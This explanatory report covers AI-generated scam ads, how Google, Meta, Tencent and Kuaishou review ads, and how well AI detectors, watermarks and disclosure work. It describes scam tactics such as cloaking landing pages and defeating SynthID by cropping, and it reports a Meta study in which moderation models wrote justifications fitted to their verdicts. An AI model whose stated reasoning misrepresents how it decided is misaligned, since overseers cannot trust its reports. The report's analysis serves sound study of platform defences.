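# Whether ad-platform review catches AI-generated scam ads, and what ad libraries show

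## Scam ads, how they are bought, and what generative AI adds

A scam ad is a paid advertisement meant to trick people out of money or personal data. Scam ads appear on Facebook, Instagram, Google, TikTok and other platforms. Many now use faces and voices made with generative AI, software that produces images, video, speech or text on request. The best-known scam ads are celebrity-bait ads, which use a public figure's face, voice or name without consent to win trust, most often in an investment that does not exist.

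Platforms try to keep such ads out through ad review, the automated and human checks they apply to an ad before and after it starts running. Some also publish an ad library, a searchable public archive of ads they have shown, which researchers use to look for scams that review missed. Most of the public evidence concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, because its library is the easiest to search and reporters have obtained internal company documents. Meta's figures may not hold for other platforms.

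### How an ad reaches a user

Google, Facebook and Amazon each sign up advertisers, find the audience, hold the auction and show the ad themselves. Together they took 78% of the world's digital advertising revenue in 2022, according to *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026), a study for the British regulator Ofcom that draws on interviews with seven former ad-safety staff from large platforms. Smaller sites often rely on outside ad networks and see only part of the data, which makes fraud harder for them to spot.

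An advertiser first opens an account in the platform's ad manager, the tool for building campaigns. It uploads the ad's image, video and text, together called the creative, and adds a link. It then picks an audience by age, gender, location or interests, or uploads a list of email addresses and asks for people who resemble those on it. It also sets a budget and a goal, such as views, clicks or purchases. On Facebook, the advertiser can pay for impressions (each showing of an ad to a user), clicks or other actions, according to Meta's developer documentation, *Bidding*.

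Review starts when the advertiser submits the ad. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a mostly automated check that begins before the ad runs, usually ends within 24 hours, and may cover the creative, the targeting and the landing page (the web page that opens when a user clicks). An ad that breaks Meta's written rules is a violating ad, whether or not it is a scam. Honest advertisers can easily break the rules, because Meta also forbids profanity and ads for cryptocurrency trading platforms that lack its written permission. Every scam ad breaks the rules too, since Meta bans deceptive offers, but a reviewer has to recognise the deception to enforce that ban.

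An ad that passes then competes in an auction for each free slot in front of a suitable user. The highest bid does not automatically win. An older Facebook guide for advertisers gives the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + user value

The estimated action rate is the probability that showing the ad to this person will produce the result the advertiser wants. User value adjusts for the ad's quality, based on people's good and bad reactions to it and their experience after the click. Meta's *Bidding Overview* likewise describes combining the bid with the probability of the result. An ad that people readily respond to can therefore win with a lower bid, even if it is a scam, unless the quality adjustment offsets that advantage. A platform can also charge a higher auction price, called a penalty bid, to an advertiser it suspects of fraud but has not banned.

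Once the ad is running, the platform counts impressions and reach, the estimated number of different accounts that saw it. Meta may review the ad again at any time. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said the large platforms also have staff check random samples of impressions to estimate prevalence, the share of all ads or impressions that are scams. The proactive rate is the share of removed violating ads that the platform found before any user reported them. A platform can have both a high proactive rate and a high prevalence, because the proactive rate leaves out ads that nobody caught.

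The interviewees added that platforms tend to judge an ad by "one click", meaning they check the landing page and nothing after it. In an investment scam, nearly everything that costs the victim money happens after that page.

### One ad, from purchase to payment

In 2025 a group of 32 media organisations published "Scam Empire", an investigation based on files leaked from two networks of call centres. Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics nonprofit, examined the advertising records and found that the call centres paid affiliates instead of buying the ads themselves (Qurium, 2025). Affiliates are independent marketing firms that earn a commission for each customer they bring in, or in this case, each victim.

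Qurium's *THE HUNT* describes how one of the two, which Qurium calls the Sapphire Network, operates. The network builds landing pages for made-up trading products with names like Bitcoin 360 AI. It lists them on a tracking service that shows affiliates which countries and languages the network wants and records which affiliate brought in each person. Hundreds of affiliates had signed up, but 20 to 25 of them did most of the work. They bought ads on Facebook, Instagram, X and Microsoft's MSN, often using a celebrity's name and sometimes a page made to look like a well-known newspaper. Affiliates also used cloaking, showing a harmless page to outsiders and the real one to intended victims. Meta explicitly forbids advertisers from hiding a destination page from its reviewers in this way.

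People who click the ad see a form asking for their name and phone number. An agent then calls and talks them through a first payment of about 250 euros or dollars. Roughly one in 14 people who fill in the form pays, and the affiliate receives about $1,000 for each one who does. The rate varies with how rich the network expects the victim to be ($1,350 for a Canadian, $1,250 for a Spaniard). Each completed form is therefore worth about $70 to the affiliate, who can bid a lot to get one. This probably gives scammers an edge over honest advertisers in the ad auction, though that is an inference.

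The call centre can afford a fee four times the first deposit because victims go on to lose much more. *THE HUNT* puts the expected take at $14,000 or more per victim. That looks high, since Qurium (2025) counted at least $275 million stolen from about 33,000 people across both networks over four years, or about $8,300 each. The lower figure also fits better with Qurium's finding that affiliates received at least a tenth of the proceeds. Both figures are well above the fee. After the first payment, the network passes the victim to what it calls its retention department, which has teams divided by language. According to Qurium's *THE MILKING*, most of the losses occur there.

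*PCC urges public to Question EVERYTHING after Surrey victim loses £20,000*, a press release from the Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner, describes the case of a retired engineer under the name David. On Facebook he saw a deepfake, a video in which AI makes a real person appear to say things they never said, of Martin Lewis, a British television presenter known for money advice. The Commissioner does not mention whether anyone had paid to promote the video. David put in £200, watched the balance on the website grow, and added £5,000. When the account showed £25,000 he asked to withdraw, and the scammers demanded £5,000 to release the funds and then £10,000 more for "faster payments". He still hears almost daily from strangers who promise to recover his money, which is usually another scam.

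Other cases are similar. In September 2026 The Irish Post reported on a man in Northern Ireland who made a small payment in response to an AI-made video ad. The scammers moved him to WhatsApp, got remote access to a computer and encouraged him to borrow, and he lost £250,000. In *We exposed a global AI scam*, the British consumer group Which? describes signing up to a scheme that used a deepfake of Elon Musk. Its staff received dozens of calls a day, all asking for £200 to £250 to begin.

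### The main kinds of scam ad

Fake investments take the most money, but shopping scams are the most common in the US Federal Trade Commission's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), which is based on fraud reports from the public. Over 40% of people who lost money to a scam on social media in 2025 said it began when they ordered something they had seen in an ad. These scams don't require AI. Some of the ads led to copies of well-known brands' websites with big discounts. Usually the goods never came, though some buyers received counterfeits.

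Scammers impersonate financial firms as well as shops. Which?'s *Investment scams surge* mentions a victim who first saw a deepfake of the politician Nigel Farage on YouTube and ended up dealing with a clone of a genuine British company.

Scam ads offering fake benefits are largely American. *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found 63 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram offering things like a $5,000 cheque from President Trump or a spending card for people on Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for the elderly. Together they had spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political ads. The group classed an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of five tests, such as offering a benefit that fact-checkers had already called fake. The totals cover all of these advertisers' political ads, only some of which used deepfakes.

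False health products, which marketers call "nutra", are supplements and miracle cures. Qurium found the affiliate business involved in nutra, gambling and dating scams as well as investment scams, so the same firms may be buying ads that look quite different. Gurley and Allen add two kinds of scam ad that take no payment from the victim. One infects the victim's device with malicious software, and the other only collects personal data for resale.

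### Three separate questions

Arguments about "AI scam ads" often conflate three questions: whether AI made the ad, whether the ad is fraudulent, and who is behind it. The answer to one often doesn't determine the answers to the others.

A perfect detector of AI images would flag some honest ads and miss some scams. For example, a small clothing shop that cannot afford a photographer might advertise its jacket on an AI-generated model, under the shop's own name, and post the real jacket to everyone who orders one. The detector would flag that ad even though it is honest. OCCRP's *Down the Bitcoin Funnel*, an investigation by a network of reporters who cover organised crime, describes ads that led to fake news stories in which the singer Adele and the footballer Marcus Rashford endorsed cryptocurrency trading. The detector would pass those stories. The ads worked much like those in the Scam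 Empire files and did not need deepfakes.

Knowing who is behind an ad does not establish whether the ad is fraudulent either. The 63 advertisers that the Tech Transparency Project found were running ads in a category for which Meta requires an official identity document and a US postal address. The name on an account may belong to neither the affiliate who designed the ad nor the call centre that profits from it. Gurley and Allen's interviewees also described honest small firms that platforms flagged as fraudulent because one administrator, perhaps a hired consultant, had run scam ads from another account.

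### What generative AI changes

Scammers have certainly used deepfakes of famous people in paid ads. The Tech Transparency Project traced one ad to footage of a speech Trump gave in the White House Rose Garden in April 2025, and found from the transcript that he had not said the words in the ad. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) also lists AI-made impersonations of public figures among the tactics scammers use repeatedly. There is less evidence on how cheap these deepfakes have become. Gurley and Allen's interviewees called the tools easy to use, and the Surrey commissioner's office made a deepfake of the commissioner for its own campaign, so the skill is evidently not rare. But there are no price lists from scammers to compare with what a fake endorsement cost before.

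The idea that AI lets a scammer produce hundreds of different versions of one ad is mostly inference. It is plausible because platforms look for new ads that match known scams, and a changed face or script could defeat the match. The Tech Transparency Project documented a simpler method that took no AI, in which one advertiser uploaded 59 identical copies of a Medicare ad. Meta took down more than three quarters of them, but the advertiser kept posting the ad. This is an example of persistence, meaning how long a scam ad stays up and whether the same operation returns after a removal. ASIS International reports that the FBI has described criminals using AI to hold thousands of differing conversations with victims, but those conversations come after the ad.

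The claim that AI helps scammers by translating quickly is also an inference. The two networks Qurium described had victims in 33 countries, and their affiliate records go back to January 2021, before today's language models were in common use. They relied on human staff who spoke the languages. AI probably makes it cheaper to enter small markets where hiring a native speaker was not worthwhile before, though none of the cases above demonstrates this.

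Forged identity papers matter because advertiser verification checks an ad buyer's legal identity. The FBI's annual report on internet crime names AI-made identity documents among criminals' tools, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That does not establish that ad buyers use them to get past a platform's checks. The fake-benefit advertisers could have shown Meta forged papers, or genuine ones belonging to someone they had paid.

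### How much people lose

Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, about eight times the $261 million reported in 2020. Reported losses rose every year in between, according to the FTC, and investment scams made up $1.1 billion of the 2025 total. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) lists losses of $794 million for Facebook, $425 million for WhatsApp and $234 million for Instagram.

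A scam that "began on social media" may have begun with a hacked friend's account, a fake romance or an unsolicited message rather than an ad, and the FTC does not report losses from paid advertising separately. The figure is also surely too low in another respect, because most victims do not report fraud. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer-complaints organisation. Multiplying the losses by twenty would be wrong, though, since people who lose a lot are presumably more likely to complain. The FTC told Congress that its total for all types of fraud in 2025 was $15.9 billion, including $7.9 billion from investment scams. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre for internet crime, recorded $8.6 billion in investment losses for the same year. The two agencies' reports overlap, so their totals cannot be added.

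The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of just over $893 million. Of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, $632 million, or about 7%, had a recorded link to AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau thinks the true numbers may be higher. A victim has to realise that AI played a part and then mention it, and the man in BBC News' *Elderly man 'broken' after losing £35k in online scams*, who had answered AI-made ads showing the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not know the images were fake. But the FBI's category also includes cloned voices on the phone and chatbots posing as lovers, so its total is neither a minimum nor a maximum for losses from AI-made ads.

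## How platforms review an ad before it runs

Google marks a newly submitted ad "Under review", then "Eligible" if it passes or "Disapproved" if it fails. According to Google's *About the ad review process*, the review covers the headline, description, keywords, images, video and landing page, and usually takes no more than one business day. Any edit restarts the process, so a scammer can't get a harmless ad approved and then rewrite it without another review.

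The landing page is harder to check because it usually sits on the advertiser's own server and can change without any edit to the ad. Google asks advertisers to finish the page before review and keep it open to its crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. Meta's *Circumventing Systems* policy requires the same access to every part of an ad, including video thumbnails. Advertisers can get around such checks by cloaking, which means showing reviewers a different page from the one users see.

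Platforms also consider the advertiser's record. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* mentions past violations and user reports. Meta checks the Pages, ad accounts and user accounts behind an ad and can restrict any of them. But when it bars one person from advertising through a shared account, the other members may still be able to advertise. An advertiser can also edit and resubmit a rejected ad, which Meta treats as a new ad.

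These help pages do not give the order of the checks. The clearest description of it comes from *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese internet company Tencent. *ARGUS* describes a quick first screen that rejects some ads outright. A larger AI model then judges the rest against the advertising rules, and staff recheck a sample of its decisions. Ads that pass go live, and the staff's corrections are used to train the model further. Google's engineers have described a similar process, with checks that need little computing for every ad and more demanding ones for a few.

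### Google's funnel in 2024 and 2025

Google's engineers published three short papers on using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to review ads. Google has since changed its system, but the papers show how this kind of review works.

Running a large model on every image ad was too expensive for Google, so Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, built a system to pick out suspects. It selects images that resemble known violations, images from accounts with past violations, and images that an older, cheaper model scores as risky. It measures resemblance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar images get similar lists. Two images count as similar if the distance between their lists is below a set threshold.

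The system then removes duplicates, inactive ads and anything the large model has already reviewed, and takes a varied sample of the rest. The large model answers a question about each sampled image, such as whether it contains sexually suggestive content. Policy experts tested different wordings of the question on a small set of labelled images and kept the best one. The system copies each verdict to near-identical images, including ones that arrive later, and uses the newly labelled images to find the next round of suspect images.

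Qiao and colleagues started with 400 million images from 30 days and sent about 400,000 of them, or one in a thousand, to the large model. Copying the model's verdicts doubled the number of violating ads found. The pipeline labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with better precision (the share of flagged ads that really break the rule). It had a smaller effect on what users saw, helping to remove just over 15% of the image-ad impressions that broke this rule.

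The rule covered sexual content, which is usually visible in the picture, while fraud often isn't. An ad with a photo of a smiling businessman next to a rising chart could come from a bank or a scammer. If it came from a new account and resembled no known violation, it might never reach the large model. Grouping should work well against identical copies, like the 59 Medicare ads that the Tech Transparency Project found. Whether two AI-made variations of an ad would get the same verdict depends on the threshold, and Qiao and colleagues give no results for that case.

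*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that moderates images by matching them to text. Experts, helped by a language model, write short descriptions of what a rule forbids and of similar things it allows. The system places images and descriptions in the same embedding space and finds the descriptions closest to each new image. If the forbidden descriptions among these outnumber the allowed ones by a set margin, the system flags the image. If the allowed ones outnumber the forbidden ones by that margin, the image passes. A large model reviews the unclear cases, and a human expert reviews those on which the large model has low confidence.

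In a test on tobacco images, 90.8% of the images this method flagged were real violations, compared with 89.1% for an older classifier. Of all the violations that either system found, this method found 63.4% and the older classifier found 48.2%. The two systems had only about 12% of these in common, so this method caught roughly a quarter of the violations the older classifier had found. Each system missed many violations that the other found, and nobody counted the tobacco ads that both missed.

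Both methods judge one ad at a time, so advertisers can submit many similar ads in the hope that some get through, according to *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace, Dogra and colleagues, 2024). The researchers instead profiled each advertiser as a whole, using its ads, websites, targeting and any public information Google held about it. They then asked Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model at the time, to describe the business and decide whether it was breaking the rule on sexual content. The model was right about 95% of advertisers in a small test sample.

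The approach was meant to clear honest advertisers whom the ordinary classifiers had flagged too often. Wallace and colleagues think it would extend easily to bad advertisers, but they did not test this. Bad advertisers could be harder to identify because scammers, unlike honest firms, have a reason to disguise themselves and can copy an honest firm's profile.

### What Google says about Gemini now

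Google reported in April 2026 that it had rebuilt much of this process around newer Gemini models. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, the models use hundreds of billions of signals, including account age, account behaviour and patterns across a campaign. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads instantly and blocking harmful ones at submission. In these text ads, Google tries out combinations of several headlines and descriptions supplied by the advertiser. Google planned to extend instant review to more formats in 2026. Keerat Sharma, who runs ads safety at Google, told the Associated Press that analysing an ad's content used to take seconds or minutes and can now take milliseconds (Newsday, 2026).

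Google contrasts Gemini with "earlier keyword-based systems", but it was already running large models on some image ads by 2024. It also says Gemini helped cut incorrect advertiser suspensions by 80%, without saying how many there had been. Google gives no precision figures for scam ads and no estimate of how many get through, so outsiders cannot tell how much better Gemini is at spotting fraud than the older funnel was.

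### Comparing the ad with its landing page

Many scams become visible only when someone compares what the ad promises with what the landing page delivers. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Meta researchers Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) describe a system they built to make that comparison. One model looks at the ad and the landing page and writes a summary of each. A smaller, text-only model reads the summaries and the rule, then decides whether the ad is misleading. When the rule changes, engineers need to retrain only the smaller model.

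Ahmed and colleagues trained the system on about 120,000 ads, most of them labeled by a larger AI model, and tested it on about 2,000 that specialists had checked. Their main score combines precision and recall (the share found) for honest ads, because wrongly blocking those loses the platform customers. The system scored 23.6% higher than a large model that was given the rule and reasoned to an answer. Because this is a relative gain, it does not show what share of misleading ads the system catches.

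Another result may matter more for new kinds of scam. The researchers trained a version of the system using only honest ads and AI-written summaries of what a misleading version would look like. This version came within 0.2% of the full one at identifying misleading ads, so a platform could start enforcing a new rule before it had collected real violations. The system also flags an ad if any of several saved copies of its landing page looks misleading. This helps when a page changes between visits, but probably not when cloaking hides the real page from Meta every time.

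Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, explain why examples are scarce. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred cases, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Their models read a piece of content together with the written policy and details of the account, such as its stated country and recent posts, and produce a probability *p* that the content breaks the policy. The system flags it if

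*p* ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that staff choose by weighing missed violations against false alarms. A platform can also set a threshold for banning an advertiser, and Meta's was 95% certainty of fraud, according to internal documents.

The models also write out their reasoning, but it doesn't always reflect how they reached the answer. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly produced justifications to fit the answer. Also rewarding the quality of the reasoning reduced the problem. The tests covered three moderation tasks at Meta and were not specifically about ads.

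### Two systems from 2026: ARGUS and BLM-Guard

ARGUS, the Tencent system, is designed to handle changes in ad rules. When a platform adds a rule, its archive still contains many ads that staff marked as acceptable before the rule existed, and a model trained on them learns to accept ads that the rule now prohibits. Ji and colleagues use one model to generate an argument that an old ad breaks the new rule and another to generate an argument that it doesn't. A third model classifies the ad based on both arguments and the text of the rule, and ARGUS is trained on those decisions.

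The ARGUS dataset has 680,700 ads from Tencent's platform, of which 480,000 comply with the rules, 168,000 break older rules and 32,700 break one of five new ones. The new rule closest to investment scams bans luring people with claims of insider information. ARGUS found 82% of the ads that broke this rule, and 78% of the ads it flagged under the rule were real violations. A model trained only on the old labels found 41%. In a separate test with 2,000 ads that used tricks such as blurred images and words replaced by others that sound the same, ARGUS still found 78% of violations, while the share found by a conventionally trained model fell from 71% to 44%.

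Tencent also tried ARGUS on a small part of its live traffic. Experts rechecked ads to measure what Ji and colleagues call the violation leakage rate, which fell from 1.42% to 0.92%. This is presumably the share of approved ads that broke a rule, not the share of violations missed, because ARGUS missed about 16% of violations in the offline tests. False alarms fell slightly, from 0.35% to 0.32%. The system handles only images and text, so it could not judge a deepfake video of a celebrity.

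*BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou that checks video ads. Its dataset contains ads of 5 to 45 seconds, sorted into seven kinds of risk with subtypes such as exaggerated income. The model analyzes still frames and a transcript of the speech, so it can detect when the two disagree. It correctly identified both the kind of risk and the subtype for 91% of ads, compared with 70% for the general-purpose model it was built from. It also found 96% of the risky ads, with few false alarms.

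These scores probably overstate BLM-Guard's performance. The test ads were ones that professional moderators had labelled, ones that automatic rules had flagged, and popular ones with few complaints. A scam good enough to fool both the moderators and its viewers would be missing from the data or, worse, included as an example of an honest ad. BLM-Guard also ignores on-screen text, because software reads the overlays in short videos unreliably. A scam video that promised huge returns only in on-screen text could get past it.

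Neither system checks the landing page. Both apply the rules of Chinese platforms, which cover many things besides fraud. Ji and colleagues' new rules, for example, include one against ads that make people anxious about their looks.

### When a person looks

At Google, automated systems remove clear violations and pass cases that need more context to trained staff, whose decisions become training data. In Tencent's live trial, ARGUS raised the share of ads that went through without any human involvement from 68.5% to 76.2%. Meta uses people "in some instances". According to an older Facebook overview quoted by Innovation Village, the company relied more on people when advertisers requested a second review than it did for the first. This directs more human attention to ads that the system has rejected, because a scammer whose ad was approved has no reason to request another review.

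Horwitz (2025), a Reuters reporter who obtained internal Meta documents, reports that when Meta's automated systems flagged an ad bought through one of its biggest Chinese agencies, the ad stayed up until a member of staff could check it. That might take days or never happen. Meta called the arrangement "mistake prevention". According to an internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

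Horwitz also tested the system by buying ads through intermediaries with access to such accounts. The ads promised a 10% weekly return on investments, which would come to more than 14,000% a year. Their status began changing from "In Review" to "Active" within 20 minutes, and they reached more than 20,000 people in a week. Meta's own tool offered him ten AI-made variants, including one advertising a "proven system" for steady weekly income, but he turned them all down. It is unclear whether review missed his ads or flagged them and left them running. In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's system shut down flagged ads immediately.

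### Review tests an ad against the rules

Even a perfect reviewer would catch only the scams that the platform's rules cover. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams targeting people there. Meta's staff found that only 23%, or about 34, broke its policies. According to an internal presentation that Horwitz saw, the rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These ads included offers of designer goods at 80% off, fake concert tickets and job offers from people pretending to work for big technology companies.

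Meta's published standards forbid any offer that uses "identified deceptive or misleading practices" to take people's money. Judging by the word "identified", staff and models probably check ads against a narrower list of known tricks, which would not include an offer that is merely too good to be true. In April 2025, staff found that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam ads. According to an internal document, Meta's policies at the time would not flag the account. Meta later said it had removed the ads for other reasons.

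The 23% figure does not apply to scam ads in general, because the police chose the examples. If review had already stopped most of the scams that clearly broke the rules, the ones left for the police to find would more often be ones the rules missed. Still, better detection would not have helped with most of this sample unless the rules had changed first.

Google also enforces its rules according to which policy an ad breaks, not how the ad was made. A spokesperson said this is why it does not publish how many AI-made ads it blocks. This does not show whether reviewers could reliably recognise AI-made content.

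### What the platforms report about their own results

Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up from 5.1 billion in 2024. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* attributes 602 million of the 2025 total, about 7%, to the policies most closely associated with scams. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* puts the equivalent 2024 figure at 415 million. This 45% rise could mean that Google got better at catching scam ads, that scammers submitted more of them, or both.

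According to the *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. It removed the rest, fewer than 83 million, only after someone had seen them. The number of violating ads that stayed up is unknown. The figure therefore doesn't support Google's best-known claim, that its systems caught over 99% of violating ads before they ran.

Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025 and took down 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This proactive rate is a less strict measure than Google's 99%. An ad that ran for a week and reached a million people would count towards Meta's 92% if Meta removed it before anyone reported it, but it would not count towards Google's 99%, so the two percentages can't be used to compare the companies.

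Neither percentage is the catch rate, which is the share of all scam ads that the platform catches. Suppose scammers submit 100 ads to a platform. It catches 50 before users report them, removes 4 after users report them and misses the other 46. The proactive rate is 50 out of the 54 it caught, or 93%, but the catch rate is 54 out of 100, or 54%. The table compares this hypothetical platform (A) with two other hypothetical ones.

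| Platform | Stopped before any report | Removed after a report | Never caught | Proactive rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 46 | 93% | 54% |
| B | 25 | 2 | 73 | 93% | 27% |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50% |

Platform B catches half as many scam ads as platform A but has the same proactive rate. Users of platform C have given up reporting, so its proactive rate is perfect even though its catch rate is slightly lower than A's. Users could give up in practice too, because they have little reason to report scams if nothing comes of it. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers sending messages, though those reports were not about ads.

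To work out a catch rate, a platform has to estimate how many scam ads it missed, for example from the random samples that staff check to measure prevalence. Meta publishes prevalence for some other harms, such as violent and graphic content, which it puts at 0.15% to 0.16% on Facebook. For scam ads it gives only the number removed and the proactive rate, and promises more comprehensive data in future reports. Any catch rate would also depend on which rules the staff applied. By the standard Meta used for the Singapore examples, they would have counted about three quarters of those scams as acceptable.

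## Whether reviewers can recognise AI-made content, and whether that helps

To look for AI in an ad's creative, reviewers can run a forensic detector on the file, check for provenance data or watermarks left by an AI tool, rely on the advertiser to disclose AI use, or match faces against a list of protected public figures. Face matching identifies those people whether or not AI put them there. All four methods work some of the time, but knowing that AI made an ad does little to help a reviewer judge whether it is a scam.

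### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector takes an image, video or sound clip and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict on whether AI made it. Older detectors look for faint statistical traces that a particular generator leaves in the pixels. Compression, resizing and cropping can weaken these traces, and a new generator leaves different ones. Newer detectors add a language model to check whether the scene makes sense.

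In *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a detector built by Meta. It reads a post's image and text, any words visible in the picture, and the video transcript. In a test on posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, 88.6% of the posts it flagged were AI-made, and it found 85.3% of all the AI-made posts.

The test used ordinary posts rather than ads, and the researchers' labelling method probably inflated the detector's score. They counted a post as AI-made if its text or comments contained terms such as "Midjourney", an image generator, or if an earlier version of the model predicted such a term. They counted everything else as real, then grouped similar posts and kept the groups that people confirmed. A fake that no commenter had noticed could easily have entered the test as a real image. The 85.3% therefore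 mostly measures detection of AI content that somebody had already recognised, whereas a deepfake endorsement works only if viewers don't recognise it.

The detector also does worse on unfamiliar material. After training on one public collection of real and fake images, it correctly classified 98.6% of other images from that collection but only 83.9% of images from a different one. It still did much better than older methods. On a third collection, of highly realistic images, it scored 86.0%, while the best of ten earlier detectors scored 62.6%. Meta keeps retraining it on new posts, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may lag behind new generators and deliberate attempts to fool it.

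Some of its known mistakes matter for scam ads. It often misses images in which only a small area is AI-made, and it does badly on material such as screenshots of documents, which somewhat resemble the fake newspaper pages that scammers use. By default it analyses a single frame of each video, and it uses the speaker's words but not the sound of the voice. This is a problem with deepfakes like the Trump one, which was made from a real speech. When a scammer changes only the lips and voice in genuine footage, there is very little for such a detector to find.

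Its written explanations were also wrong more often for video (over 10%) than for images (under 5%). In one case, the model described fingers blending unnaturally when they did not. A human reviewer who trusted that explanation could reject a legitimate ad.

Meta uses this detector to find accounts that post a lot of AI content and to show their posts less often to new and occasional users, leaving popular creators alone. It has not deployed the detector against fraud.

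People without access to Meta's systems have to use general-purpose tools, which can be much less accurate. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to check 104,562 images from the websites and X accounts of candidates for US political office. The model flagged 6.1% of them as AI-made. In an earlier test on 340 images, half of them labelled AI-made by a previous study, the model agreed with that study's labels 78.3% of the time. Misses made up 16.5% of the 340 images and false alarms 5.2%, so the model missed about a third of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others.

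With a false-alarm rate of one in ten, the model would have flagged about 10% of campaign photos even if no candidate had used AI, but it flagged only 6.1%. It must have raised false alarms less often on campaign photos than on the test images, though it is unclear how much of the 6.1% is error. The upward trend is probably more reliable. Gueorguieva and colleagues combined the image results with those of a separate text detector and found significantly more AI content in 2025 than in 2024 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures.

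### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data is a record attached to a file that lists the tool used to make the file and sometimes later edits. The best-known format is Content Credentials, an industry standard. Taking a screenshot usually removes the record, and saving the file in another format can too, so scammers can get rid of it without any skill.

A watermark is harder to remove because the generator hides it in the pixels or the sound. *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google began using its watermark, SynthID, to automatically detect and label ads made with generative AI tools. The news site Indicator reported that a student made an image of New York's Roosevelt Island with Gemini, cropped it heavily and added random distortions to the pixels, after which Gemini's check no longer worked. SynthID also covers only images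 made with Google's tools. Finding the watermark is therefore strong evidence that AI made an image, but not finding it means very little.

Platforms also fail to label AI content when nobody is trying to hide it. Over three weeks, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found that the platforms correctly labelled only 169, about a third. These were ordinary posts, and the platforms may treat ads differently.

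### What advertisers disclose

Disclosure is the cheapest method for a platform. The advertiser ticks a box or writes a line in the ad, and users see a label. Google offers advertisers an AI label setting, but using it does not guarantee compliance with any particular law, according to Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026). Election advertisers must tick a box if their ads contain synthetic or digitally altered content. Meta adds its own labels when advertisers use its AI tools, and can also label ads made with some outside tools. According to ContentGrip's *Meta adds AI ad labels as synthetic creative becomes routine*, the label sits in the ad's information menu, so a user who doesn't open the menu won't see it.

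Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media, tried to measure how often advertisers disclose AI. Meta's ad library has no field that marks AI-made ads, so in September 2026 the company searched it for the names of 509 companies and ran the images and videos it found through its own detector. The detector flagged 3,379 of 37,768 files, or 8.9%, as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of the flagged files mentioned AI in the ad's text (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). About 70% of the flagged files that the company classified by style were meant to pass as a real photo or video, and 46% showed a person.

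Resemble AI has a commercial interest in a high count. Its "undisclosed" files may include some that Meta labelled in the information menu, because Resemble AI counted only disclosures in the ad's text. It also checked 971 files for provenance data and found none, but the files came from Meta's library, and Meta may have removed any provenance data the advertisers had left in when it processed them.

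The company calls all its rates minimums because it did not check the sound in its main sample. When it did check the sound, in a smaller sample of betting and cryptocurrency ads, it identified 62 of the 142 fakes by sound alone. This is good reason to think the detector missed some AI content, but 8.9% is a true minimum only if the missed files outnumber the real ones the detector wrongly flagged.

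The sample also consists mainly of brands rather than scammers, because Resemble AI searched for the names of 509 companies, including Temu, Wayfair and Lufthansa. Resemble AI found some scam pages that used a brand's name as bait and put them in a separate group. But the search would have missed a scam ad featuring a politician and an invented trading platform unless the ad also mentioned one of those companies. The 8.9% is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how much honest advertising is AI-made.

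Political candidates rarely disclose AI either, even though they campaign under their own names. Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed 505 X posts with images that their detector had flagged and found no disclosure from the candidate or from X. They found only one disclosure across all the campaign websites they searched. The study covered ordinary posts and web pages, not paid ads. Many of these omissions may be legal, because nearly all state laws on AI in elections cover only "materially deceptive" content.

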